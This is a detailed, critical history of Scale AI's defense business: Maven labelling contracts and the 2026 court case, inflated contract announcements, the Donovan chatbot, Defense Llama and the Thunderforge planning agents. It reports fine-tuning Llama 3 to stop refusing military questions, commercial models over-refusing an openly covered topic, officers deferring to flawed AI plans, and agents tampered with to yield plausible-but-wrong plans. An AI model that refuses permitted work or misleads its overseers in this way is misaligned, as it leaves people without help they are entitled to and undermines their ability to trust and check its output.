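# Scale AI's turn from self-driving data labelling to defense work

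## From self-driving cars to the first Pentagon contracts, 2016 to 2022

Scale AI is an American company, based in San Francisco, that prepares data that other organisations use to train artificial intelligence. Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded it in 2016, and its first large customers were companies trying to build self-driving cars. In 2020 it began selling to the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Wang ran Scale until June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company and hired him. By then he was a leading proponent of the view that the United States is in an "AI war" with China, and Scale had announced a series of military projects. The contracts behind those announcements differed a good deal in what the Pentagon bought and how much it paid.

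### Labelling for self-driving cars

Wang and Guo had worked together at Quora, the question-and-answer website, and started Scale through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new companies. Their product was data labelling, also called annotation, in which people mark up raw data so that a model can learn from it. A self-driving car has to find the pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles around it, and a model usually learns to do this by training on a very large number of street scenes that people have already labelled.

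At any moment in a test drive, the car's cameras record images, which a computer stores as grids of colour values. Its lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, records a three-dimensional cloud of points. Neither recording identifies which parts are a pedestrian and which are a lamp post. The car company sends both to the labelling company with rules on which classes of object to mark, how far away an object must be for the worker to skip it, and whether a cyclist and a bicycle count as one object or two.

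The worker draws a tight rectangle around each object in the camera image and picks its class from a list. In the lidar cloud, the worker draws a three-dimensional box defined by seven numbers: three for its position, three for its size and one for the direction it faces. The worker also gives each object an identity number and keeps it the same in the next frame, so that the model can learn how pedestrians move as well as what they look like. A second worker checks the boxes, and the customer receives a file that lists every object in the scene.

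During training, the model produces its own boxes for the same frame. Software measures how much they differ from the human-drawn boxes and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. If the worker missed a pedestrian, the model learns that this patch of road was empty, so customers care as much about checking the boxes as drawing them.

General Motors bought this service, as did Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, and Lyft, which then had its own self-driving unit. In August 2019 Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, invested $100 million in Scale at a valuation above $1 billion.

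Workers outside the United States did much of the labelling. In 2017 Scale set up Remotasks, a platform that gives labelling tasks to freelancers, with facilities in Southeast Asia and Africa. Many of its workers in the Philippines were contractors not covered by labour law. After Remotasks expanded into India and Venezuela, competition pushed the pay for some tasks below one cent, and late payment was reportedly common. In 2022 the Oxford Internet Institute found that the platform met minimum standards of fair work on one of ten criteria.

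Around the same time, the self-driving market weakened. Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021, and in October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which they had funded together. Scale cut a fifth of its staff in January 2023. Scale is private and does not publish revenue by industry, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble came from car makers. Its business later recovered. In *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, a Forbes investigation from February 2024, Jeans and Cai reported that Scale's annualised revenue rose from about $250 million in early 2022 to $750 million in late 2023. They attributed the growth to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a language model's answers and developers use the ratings to improve it.

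### The same work on drone and satellite imagery

Training software to find trucks in drone video requires much the same labels as training a self-driving car. Each object needs a rectangle around it, a class, and an identity that persists from frame to frame. The Pentagon's main customer for such labels was Project Maven, a programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the military and the intelligence services, said Maven's algorithms detect, track and classify objects and rely heavily on "robust data labeling" (NGA, 2024).

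Maven began in April 2017 with drone footage. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that special operators in Somalia found the first software useless and disconnected it. Even after improvements, more than half of its detections were wrong. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's involvement, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In 2020, the year Scale won its first Pentagon contract, Maven also started training models on satellite photographs.

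Overhead images do bring difficulties of their own. Objects are often small and stand close together, and a label that is slightly off can land on the wrong one. Labelling companies measure this with intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that two boxes share by the total area that they cover:

IoU = area of overlap ÷ area of union

If a worker draws a box of the right size but too far to one side, the score is (w − d) ÷ (w + d), where w is the object's width and d is the error. An error of five pixels gives a score of about 90% (95 ÷ 105) on a vehicle 100 pixels wide, but 33% (5 ÷ 15) on one ten pixels wide.

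An auditor then sets a threshold. Boxes that reach it count as true positives (TP). Boxes that match no real object count as false positives (FP), and objects that the worker missed count as false negatives (FN). A single grade, the F1 score, combines the counts:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a scene contains 100 vehicles and a worker draws 95 boxes, of which 90 pass. The five false positives and ten false negatives give an F1 score of 180 ÷ 195, or 92%. The score depends on the threshold for passing a box. A lower threshold counts some misplaced boxes as correct without anyone redrawing them. Scale later lost its place on Maven because of the choice of threshold.

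### How to read a Pentagon contract

A contract's ceiling is the most it may pay. The obligation, which is the money the government has committed, can be far lower, especially early on. In August 2025 the Army Research Laboratory gave Scale an agreement with a ceiling of $99.5 million. Three weeks later, HigherGov's *W911QX25DA011*, a page in a commercial database of procurement records, showed $2.3 million obligated.

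A blanket purchase agreement (BPA) is a standing agreement that lets agencies order from approved vendors, who are paid nothing under it until an agency places an order. Other transaction authority (OTA) lets the Pentagon buy prototypes, and later production, outside ordinary procurement rules. Scale has held small OTA awards. Govly's *Project Ascend OTA Contract Awarded to Scale AI, Inc* lists one from the Defense Information Systems Agency for $1.26 million, with a ceiling of $2.07 million.

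### The 2020 contract

Scale registered as a federal contractor in January 2020, according to HigherGov's *Scale Ai*, and won its first Pentagon contract that September. Wang has said a 2018 trip to China helped prompt the move into defense.

Jeans and Cai reported that this first contract was for Project Maven. They put its value at around $100 million over four years, of which the government had paid close to $80 million by early 2024. Three sources told them that the contract brought in most of Scale's federal revenue as of 2023. Maven needed a new labelling vendor, and several people said the Pentagon had asked Scale to apply. One person said officials had prepared the contract with Scale in mind and "held their hand through the process". John Brennan, who ran Scale's public sector business, declined to discuss Maven because of publicity clauses. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department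 follows its acquisition rules but declined to comment on the negotiations.

The matching procurement record is HigherGov's *W911QX20C0051*. The Army Contracting Command's office at Adelphi, Maryland, awarded the contract for the Army Research Laboratory. Neither Maven nor the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's AI office at the time, appears in the record. The official description is of research into "high-quality annotated datasets" for machine learning. The contract's link to Maven therefore rests on the people who spoke to Forbes, though its date, length and amount fit, as do the Maven contracts that followed.

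Edwards (2020), in *Scale AI Gets Potential $91M Army Contract*, reported that the Army had received one bid and would initially commit $16.5 million. The single bid is weak evidence that the Pentagon had already chosen its vendor, because the Army made the award under a broad agency announcement. This is a standing invitation for research proposals in which officials judge each proposal on its merits instead of ranking rivals for one defined job, so a single bid is unremarkable. The Forbes sources' accounts are stronger evidence that the award was guided.

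The contract, which Scale did not publicise, started at $90.9 million, and its potential value rose to $110.2 million. By the time it ended on September 14, 2024, the government had obligated $105.6 million, or 96% of that potential value.

It is hard to tell how much Scale's labels improved Maven. The programme's budget is classified, and Kraus notes that the Pentagon has for years exempted it from freedom-of-information requests. Maven's reach grew while Scale was under contract. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an American Army corps used Maven to pass as many as 267 possible targets to the Ukrainians in one day. Soldiers view the detections on the Maven Smart System, a platform built by another company, Palantir. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that in September 2026 a Pentagon official put the platform's users at more than 100,000.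 That figure measures the spread of Palantir's software, not the quality of the labels.

### After the contract expired

NGA had taken over Maven in 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*, and it kept Scale on when the Army contract ran out. NGA's *Contract Announcements* list a one-year, $24 million "Maven Data Labeling Services Bridge" awarded to Scale on July 29, 2024. A bridge contract keeps work going while an agency holds a competition for the long-term contract. In this case, that was Sequoia, a labelling contract worth up to $708.3 million over as long as seven years. NGA awarded it to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020, on September 25, 2025.

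Scale protested to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts, and in January 2026 it sued. The Court of Federal Claims' opinion, *Scale Ai, Inc. v. United States* (2026), describes in unusual detail how Scale labels military imagery. Workers Scale calls Attempters draw the first boxes and must maintain 70 to 75% accuracy. Reviewers, who must reach 95%, then check every scene. Auditors check a sample of the reviewed work and calculate an F1 score, for which Scale counted a box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) was 20% or more.

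NGA had rated Scale's oral presentation on quality control "Outstanding", but changed its view after reading the written proposal. The evaluators doubted that review could reliably lift work from 70% to 95%, whereas Enabled Intelligence proposed to require 95% from the people who drew the first boxes and then check all of their work. The evaluators also objected to the 20% threshold, which was lower than the one NGA already used to test Maven and the 50% or more used for xView1, a public set of labelled satellite images. By the formula above, a box can be off target by two-thirds of an object's width and still pass at 20%, compared with one-third at 50%. In a row of parked vehicles, a box that is off by two-thirds of a width lies mostly on the neighbouring vehicle. NGA recorded a "Deficiency", and under the competition's rules one was enough to rule out a proposal.

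Scale answered that Maven's objects are small and overlapping, which makes a high threshold unrealistic. Geometry partly supports this, since the same drawing error lowers IoU far more on a small object than on a large one. But Scale's lawyers cited nothing in the record to support the point, and the judge upheld the award on July 31, 2026. He had to decide only whether NGA's reasons were rational, and he acknowledged that both companies' methods might have produced equally accurate labels, so the ruling is weak evidence that Scale's past labels were bad. It did confirm that Scale had lost the follow-on to the work that had supplied most of its federal revenue.

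### The 2022 agreement with the JAIC

Scale's first big defense announcement concerned a different deal. The JAIC first built AI tools itself, but by early 2021 it had shifted to helping the rest of the Pentagon buy them. That February, it asked for proposals to test and evaluate AI systems. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* reported that the office planned to sign several blanket purchase agreements, with a ceiling of a little over $249 million. Jane Pinelis, who led testing at the JAIC, said the purpose was to connect military units with vendors through a ready-to-use contract.

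On February 1, 2022, Scale AI (2022) announced that it had won a "$249 million-ceiling" agreement with the JAIC, and called itself a "government-wide AI partner". The announcement described the company's tools and quoted Wang on the importance of continuous testing. It did not mention any other vendor. The trade site GovConWire reported in its headline that Scale had been "Awarded $249M".

JAIC published its own notice that month. The Army had signed agreements on its behalf with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses and 35 large, and the ceiling for each agreement was up to $15 million. The arithmetic changes the meaning of the headline figure:

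| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ceiling that Scale announced | $249 million |
| Even split among 79 vendors | about $3.2 million each |
| Most that one vendor's agreement could pay | $15 million |
| All 79 agreements at their maximum | $1,185 million |
| Obligated to Scale | $0 |

Seventy-nine agreements at $15 million each would total nearly five times the overall ceiling, so $15 million was a cap, not the amount each vendor was expected to receive. Even a vendor that reached the cap would have received 6% of the sum in Scale's announcement.

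The last row comes from HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073*, the record of Scale's own agreement. The record lists no orders and no money obligated. Officials last modified it in April 2025, more than three years after the award. They have extended the ordering period by a year, to January 27, 2027, so an order remains possible. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which absorbed the JAIC in 2022, now appears as the funding office.

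Jeans and Cai called the announcement misleading because it left out the other companies, and two Scale insiders confirmed to them that the agreement had paid nothing. The wording was literally accurate, because Scale did write "ceiling" and the procurement record lists the full $249 million for its agreement. But a reader who did not know how a blanket purchase agreement works would still have thought that the Pentagon had set aside a quarter of a billion dollars for one company.

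Brennan replied to Forbes that Scale had ongoing contracts under "several different contract vehicles", meaning the standing agreements and marketplaces through which agencies buy. Scale AI's *Contracts* page does list several. Besides the testing agreement, it includes one for preparing data, a Pentagon marketplace called Tradewinds, and two general catalogues of software and services. These too only permit Scale to sell, and bring in no money by themselves. But because agencies have several ways to buy, an unused agreement doesn't prove that a customer is uninterested. The CDAO made a large purchase from Scale in September 2025, with a first commitment of $40.7 million, but left the 2022 agreement unused. It bought through a new contract with a ceiling of $100 million, as Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) reported.

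## Donovan and Defense Llama: language models for military staff, 2023 and 2024

Until 2023, Scale's military work went into software that other organisations built and ran. In May of that year it introduced its own platform, Donovan, for officers and intelligence analysts. Users type questions about their organisation's documents into a chat window, and a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, writes the answers.

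AI developers already paid Scale to improve their language models, and its Pentagon customers had more text than their staffs could read. But Scale lacked knowledge of how officers plan. A team of Scale volunteers worked on this with the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, which trains military planners. For one of the school's exercises, on deterring an adversary, they loaded doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic writing on deterrence into an experimental planning model called Hermes. The lesson for officers, according to an account of the project in War on the Rocks, was that "you cannot rely on others to understand your profession."

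### How Donovan works

The main technical difficulty is the volume of text. In a letter to employees on May 10, 2023, quoted by The Cipher Brief, Wang wrote that Donovan was on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and was ingesting over 100,000 pages of live data. At 300 words a page, that is over 30 million words. The standard version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that Donovan used, could process about 3,000 words at a time that spring. The software therefore has to find the few relevant pages before the model writes anything.

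According to Scale's own description, reproduced in Ohio State University's *Donovan* (2023), the platform first ingests emails, intelligence reports, orders and satellite imagery from wherever the customer stores them, then organises them so that a language model can work with them. Scale AI's current product page, *Donovan*, shows the later stages as a chain from a knowledge base through retrieval and a "reranker" to the language model.

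Retrieval systems of this kind usually cut documents into short passages and convert each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. They convert the user's question in the same way and compare the two lists by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

q is the list of numbers for the question and p is the list for the passage. The top of the formula multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. Passages on the same subject as the question score close to 1. For example, with two numbers in each list, a question at (3, 1) scores 0.99 against a passage at (2, 1) and 0.32 against one at (0, 2), so the software fetches the first. The reranker then does a slower, closer comparison of the question with each fetched passage and keeps the best few.

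In a demonstration that Scale gave in 2023, Donovan identifies a suspicious Chinese vessel near Taiwan, and an officer wants to know more (Washington Post, republished in Stars and Stripes, 2023). Suppose the officer asks where the ship has been in the past month. Retrieval might fetch 50 passages, including port records, sighting reports and a news item about another ship with a similar name. The reranker keeps five. The model receives the question, those five passages and an instruction to answer from them. It writes a short summary that links each statement to its source. If the item about the other ship is among the five, the summary may be fluent, properly cited and wrong, and the officer can catch the mistake only by opening the link.

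In the demonstration, Donovan next suggested ways to learn more, such as sending a plane over the ship or pulling recent satellite images. Image-recognition software then found high levels of radiation, and the officer alerted superiors and sent a drone. Ordinary satellite photographs do not record radiation, so this part is better read as a sales story than as an account of something the product could do.

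Customers can choose the underlying model. An earlier version of Scale AI's page listed a model from the Canadian company Cohere, and the current one shows models from Meta and Google. Staff may not paste classified text into a public chatbot, so Donovan runs inside government networks, including some with no connection to the internet. Scale used this as a selling point in slides it showed to special operations staff in March 2024, which Poulson published in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*. Craig Martell, then head of the CDAO, had warned that typing something into a public AI tool was like releasing it to the public, and Scale devoted one slide to arguing that Donovan was not such a tool.

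### The XVIII Airborne Corps announcement

In its 2023 press release, Scale said the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that commands several divisions, would use Donovan for "critical use cases". Scale also said Donovan could shorten the air tasking order cycle from three days to hours.

An air tasking order assigns aircraft to missions for a given day. To produce one, planners choose targets, match them with weapons and aircraft, write the order and send it to the squadrons. A language model could plausibly speed up the reading and drafting. But commanders still have to settle priorities and crews have to prepare, so cutting the whole cycle to hours would take much more than new software. An air operations centre normally writes the order, and a ground headquarters such as the corps mainly sends it requests.

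Jeans and Cai reported in Forbes that Colonel Joe O'Callaghan of the corps told Scale executives after the release that they had overstated the partnership. The reporters' sources said Scale had no access to the corps's air tasking orders at the time, and no one had approved Donovan for critical uses. Months later, two people said, General Michael Kurilla watched a live demonstration and told Wang that Donovan was not ready for production. Kurilla led US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East.

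Brennan, Scale's public sector head, denied the second account and said Kurilla "did not say that to us". He did not deny the first, that O'Callaghan complained about the press release, but said that Scale stood by the release and that he could not discuss contractual agreements. The sources' point about access was also specific enough for Scale to rebut if it was wrong, so the first account is better supported.

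Wang responded to the doubts by telling Forbes that "more than 80 government organizations" used Donovan. Scale was then promoting a free trial on its website, and it did not respond when Jeans and Cai asked whether the count included organisations that had signed up for the trial. Brennan told them that Scale had 20 active government contracts, including those for labelling work as well as Donovan. Unless contracts covered several organisations each, most of the 80 cannot have been paying customers. Two sources said that trials and pilots accounted for most of Donovan's use in late 2023, and that Scale was struggling to turn them into full contracts.

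Several military units and students at Marine Corps University were also trying the product that year, according to the Post. In July, Bloomberg reported that the CDAO was testing five language models, and Scale said Donovan was one of them. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer called an early test "highly successful", according to OODA Loop, but the Pentagon did not disclose which models it had tested.

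### Donovan in war games, 2025 and 2026

The most detailed public accounts of officers using Donovan come from the US Army War College. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, described a week-long war game at the secret classification level in late May 2025. The staff found that Donovan could not calculate reliably, reasoned poorly about geography and did not remember earlier exchanges unless users managed this themselves.

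The first two faults matter a great deal in planning. Suppose a convoy 20 kilometres long has to travel 300 kilometres at 40 kilometres an hour. The lead vehicle takes 7.5 hours and the last arrives half an hour later, so the convoy occupies the road for eight hours. A language model working alone predicts a plausible figure from patterns in text and may not do the division. The usual remedy is to connect the model to a calculator or a mapping program. Scale's earlier product page advertised that Donovan could use tools and query databases, so either the War College's version lacked the right ones or nobody had connected them.

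The faults remained. GIDE, a series of Pentagon experiments, was paying for the Donovan licences, and Wilcox and Pfaff wrote that this arrangement gave the government no way to fund further development. They partly blamed the procurement system. Two years after Donovan's launch, at least some of its military use still depended on a budget for experiments.

Two more exercises that July showed how officers responded to Donovan's answers. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, reported that one team in a Pacific war game used Donovan with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a classified network. Donovan's first plan ignored limits on resources, and the team built on it. The team noticed the flaw about 30 minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

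In the other exercise, Army strategists drew up a response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf concluded that generative AI is inherently unable to make inferences about situations without precedent. One exercise can't support a claim that broad. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the strategists made the same omission as Donovan, and OpenAI has since released far stronger models than GPT-4o. The episode of the flawed plan is more useful evidence because it concerns people's willingness to defer to the model, which a better model might increase. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal, and the two articles represent one group's experience, since Wilcox co-wrote both.

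Scale has since made a similar point in a 2026 policy paper, *Agentic Warfare*, writing that military experiments with AI in war games had produced "promising pilots, but too little comparative evidence". It urged the Pentagon to compare staffs that have AI tools with staffs that do not, because senior leaders lacked "credible proof of which tools improve planning speed". In 2023, Scale had said publicly that its tool could cut three days of planning to hours.

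Donovan remains on sale. GovCon Wire reported that the CDAO's $100 million agreement with Scale covers Donovan on networks up to Top Secret. In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a Scale article from November 2026, Mohamed referred to "dozens of production deployments" with governments, but gave no figure for Donovan or the US military. His claim of production use is stronger than Wang's claim of 80 organisations, but equally hard to check.

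Competitors have taken much of the market for general-purpose tools. The Army's language-model workspace runs on software from another company, Ask Sage (U.S. Army, *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, 2025). The Pentagon also has its own portal, GenAI.mil, where it added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to Google's Gemini in August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). For data analysis, a Pentagon AI chief said that the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). No public evidence shows that Donovan was one of them, but officers can now get a chatbot or a single view of the battlefield without it.

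### Defense Llama

On November 4, 2024, Scale announced Defense Llama, a language model to go inside Donovan. Scale made it by fine-tuning Llama 3, a model that Meta lets others download and alter. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, explained the need for Defense Llama in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* (2024). Developers train civilian chatbots to refuse questions about warfare, along with subjects such as drug use and human trafficking. He thought this sensible for the general public, but the models still refused when approved officials used them on classified networks. An officer who asks for help with a plan, even in an exercise, and is told to seek a diplomatic solution "will get very upset"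 and slam the laptop closed, Tadross said.

Scale's training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law (the law of war), and Pentagon policies on armed conflict and AI ethics. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a question with a good answer, and software measures how unlikely the model finds that answer:

loss = −ln(probability of the answer)

Suppose Llama 3 assigns a probability of 0.9 to opening its reply with an apology and 0.02 to opening with the substantive answer in the training example. The loss for the answer's opening words is −ln(0.02), or 3.9. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which falls to 0.7 when the probability reaches 0.5. Training on many examples makes the model answer questions it used to refuse. Scale also used reinforcement learning from human feedback to replace the chatty tone of social media with the house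 style of American intelligence reports.

Fine-tuning is good at changing a model's tone, vocabulary and the range of questions it will answer. It is less dependable for teaching facts, and it doesn't give the model recent intelligence, so users still depend on Donovan's retrieval for that. Training on the law of war makes the model more likely to bring up the law, but no part of the process tests whether a particular strike would be lawful.

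Tadross put questions to Defense Llama and a commercial model side by side for DefenseScoop. The commercial model refused to say what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, while Defense Llama wrote several paragraphs on missiles, cyber warfare and armed groups. Historians and journalists cover this subject openly, so the refusal was excessive for a military user. The demonstration showed that Defense Llama would answer, but DefenseScoop relied on Tadross for the accuracy of the answer, which he said was "very much in line with what they've actually done".

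### Meta's change of policy

Meta's terms for Llama had prohibited military use. On the day Scale announced its model, Meta opened Llama to American defense and national security agencies and their contractors. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale. According to Fortune (2024), Nick Clegg, Meta's policy chief, wrote that Scale was fine-tuning Llama for "specific national security team missions". Fortune also noted that Meta was an investor in Scale.

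The new policy gave Scale public permission for work it had already done. DefenseScoop reported that Scale had spent the past year developing the model and that some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces around the world, already had access. Scale described the project as a collaboration with Meta, so Meta presumably approved it before changing the published terms. The old ban had been hard to enforce on a model that anyone could download. Reports had recently surfaced that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used Llama to build a tool with potential military uses. But an American contractor selling to the Pentagon needed a licence its customer could rely on.

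### The bombing advice in Scale's advertising

Scale's web page for Defense Llama showed a sample exchange in which a user asked which JDAMs an F-35B jet could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting collateral damage. A JDAM is a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. The answer recommended three bombs weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds.

The Intercept (2024) showed this exchange to weapons and targeting specialists, who found fault with both the question and the answer. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, said the answer got a warhead designation wrong and that the US arsenal contained no 500-pound penetrating bomb. He added that the user, by asking for a JDAM and for the building's destruction, had already ruled out the weapons generally chosen to limit harm to bystanders. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research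 Services, said the user had not specified what the building was or where it was. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said anyone who proposed choosing weapons this way would be "laughed out of the room". Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, thought relying on such a tool would bypass planners' legal obligations.

Scale's spokesperson, Heather Horniak, replied that the picture was only meant to show that a customised model can respond to military questions. She said it was "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical website example as the output of the deployed model. Scale then added a caption, "for demo purposes only". Scale did not answer when asked whether military customers were using the model as the advertisement showed. Meta declined to comment.

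If Horniak was right about the picture, the experts' corrections are weak evidence of how well the deployed model performs. They do show that Scale advertised the product as accurate using an example that apparently no munitions specialist had checked. The live demonstration for DefenseScoop is better evidence about the model itself. The Intercept treated it as the same scenario, but Tadross's question left the choice of weapon open and mentioned a civilian facility nearby. The model's answer covered the hardness of the target, the distance to the facility and the time available, which meets some of the experts' objections. DefenseScoop did not print the full answer, so outside experts could not check the technical details.

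If real targeting teams would never ask such a question, as Bryant said, the person most likely to ask it is an analyst without weapons training, who is also the least likely to notice an error. Jenzen-Jones identified this risk. Eight months later, the War College team deferred to Donovan even though it had more relevant expertise than such an analyst and had already seen that its plan was flawed.

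### Testing and availability

Scale AI wrote in its announcement, *Defense Llama* (2024), that the training enabled "accurate, meaningful, and relevant responses", but it gave no test results. According to Maginative's *Scale AI and Meta Introduce Defense Llama*, Scale said it had evaluated the model on benchmarks specific to the Defense Department. Web searches turn up no published scores or independent evaluation.

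Few companies were better placed than Scale AI to provide test results for Defense Llama. In February 2024 it had announced that it would design tests for the CDAO to use on language models across the Pentagon. Some results may be classified, but Scale could use public material to test whether the model states the law of war correctly, or how often it describes weapons that don't exist. Scale's Donovan page displays a sample scorecard for two ordinary models, with entries for factual accuracy and hallucination rate.

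Scale still offered Defense Llama in October 2026, when that page named it as an existing model customers could use. It is one of several options. The sample agent on the same page runs on Meta's standard Llama 3.3, and the War College's Pacific game used GPT-4o. Scale has not said how many users chose Defense Llama.

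## Thunderforge, the later contracts and the weight of defense in the business

On March 5, 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys prototypes from commercial technology companies, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a system of AI agents for planning military campaigns. Each agent is a language model that is connected to other software, such as a database or a simulator, and works through several steps of a task without a new prompt for each one. Thunderforge gave Scale the chance to build the AI battle planning that Wang had called for in 2022.

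### How staffs plan by hand

American joint staffs plan in seven steps. They receive the task, analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, war-game them, compare them, get the commander's approval for one and write the full plan. A course of action is one way to do the job, such as reinforcing an island by sea through two ports instead of by air.

Collecting the facts takes up much of the planning time. Planners need readiness reports, transport timetables, bridge load limits, and stocks of ammunition and spare parts. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, this information is stored in ageing, incompatible computer systems, and staff officers spend hundreds of hours compiling it.

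Officers usually war-game a course of action by talking it through in turns. One group makes a move, another responds as the enemy would, and the first group adjusts. Specialists can also test the plan with computer models, but the runs may take days and the results are hard to read. Scale AI wrote in its white paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) that staffs often drop modelling first in a crisis, and that a plan for a whole theatre can take two years. Scale was selling a product meant to solve these problems, so it had reason to quote the longest figure. But DIU had made the same basic complaint when it asked companies for proposals, calling joint planning "complex, time-consuming, and resource-intensive" (DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025)).

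### What Thunderforge adds

Suppose a planner in the Pacific has to reinforce an island, and one of its two ports may close. The planner types the problem in ordinary language. One agent fetches the readiness reports and port capacities. Others draft courses of action and check each for weaknesses in logistics, air power or naval operations. An agent then runs each draft through a simulator and writes up the results. Other agents can rerun the simulation with one variable changed, such as the day the port closes. The planner changes or rejects the options and takes the best ones to the commander, who decides.

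One of the first simulators that Scale set out to connect was SAFE-SiM, which comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and models operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Because the agents operate the simulator, planners can run it without a specialist and far more often. The benefit of more runs is easy to calculate. If a course of action succeeds in a share p of n runs, the uncertainty in that share is:

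standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose one option succeeds in 62% of runs and another in 58%. With 100 runs of each, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the four-point gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 runs of each, the standard error falls to half a point, and the first option is clearly better in the simulator. But more runs don't correct a wrong assumption. If the enemy has too few missiles in the model, all 10,000 runs contain that error, and the ranking looks just as certain.

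DIU's original request included drafts of operations plans and orders. By January 2026, Scale AI was saying that language models already did that paperwork "with ease" and that Thunderforge was for work that needs more judgement, above all developing courses of action. This work is more ambitious, and it is harder to check because an officer has no template for a good course of action, as there is for a draft order.

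Scale leads the project and builds the agents, while Microsoft supplies language models. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, contributes Lattice, a platform that shares data between systems. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Anduril was adding Scale's language-model software to Lattice's modelling and simulation tools.

### Progress and cost

The first users were European Command and Indo-Pacific Command, which went back to its older name, Pacific Command, in June 2026 (U.S. Pacific Command, 2026). DIU planned to extend the system to other commands if it met expectations.

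The Pacific headquarters moved first. In May 2025 its director of requirements and resources, Bob Stephenson, said the staff would use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. According to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), the staff was already using language models to assess courses of action and hoped to use them later to follow a battle in progress. The command tested some of Thunderforge's capabilities in a tabletop exercise that June, while the project was still at an early stage, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Seven months later Scale wrote that testing was "underway" at both commands. Plans that update themselves from live sensor data, Scale's stated eventual goal, were "not yet a capability".

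Scale's advertising that autumn was bolder. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for an e-book, promised to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%" and cited results from Thunderforge at the two commands. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, reports the fuller claim that a "leading defense research organization" had found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work at least as good.

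A comparison with control groups is the right kind of test, and Scale itself had complained that the Pentagon ran too few of them. But mission analysis is only one of the seven steps. If it takes a fifth of the total time, finishing it in 36% less time shortens the whole process by about 7%, so Scale's promise about total planning time goes well beyond this result. The summary also omits the name of the research organisation, the number of teams and how quality was judged. Without these details, the 36% is a marketing claim, though a more specific one than Scale made for Donovan in 2023.

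Nobody has published the deal's price. Scale refused to give The Washington Times (2025) a figure, and DIU did not answer the newspaper's question about it. The only clue is in *Scale AI announces multimillion-dollar defense deal*, a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego, where an anonymous source describes the deal as "multimillion-dollar", which could mean $3 million or $90 million.

### Errors, deference and escalation

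Bryce Goodman, who led Thunderforge for DIU, described its main technical problem to IEEE Spectrum. A language model might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia, and the reasoning can look thoughtful until someone questions it and finds no logic there. A simulator with a map would catch that error but not a mistaken belief that an ally will open its ports, because whoever sets up the run supplies such assumptions. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues more broadly that many claims about military AI remain untested and that errors can cascade until a system mistakes civilians for targets.

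Human review is supposed to catch the errors that remain, but officers may defer to the software, as one team in the Army War College's Pacific war game did with Donovan. Scale acknowledges in its white paper that an enemy who tampered with an agent could get it to produce "plausible-but-wrong courses of action humans approve under tempo". Even without tampering, the volume of output makes review harder. If agents produce 1,000 variants of a plan and an officer needs ten minutes to read each, reading them all takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks. In practice the officer reads only the few that the software ranks highest, and misses any better option ranked lower.

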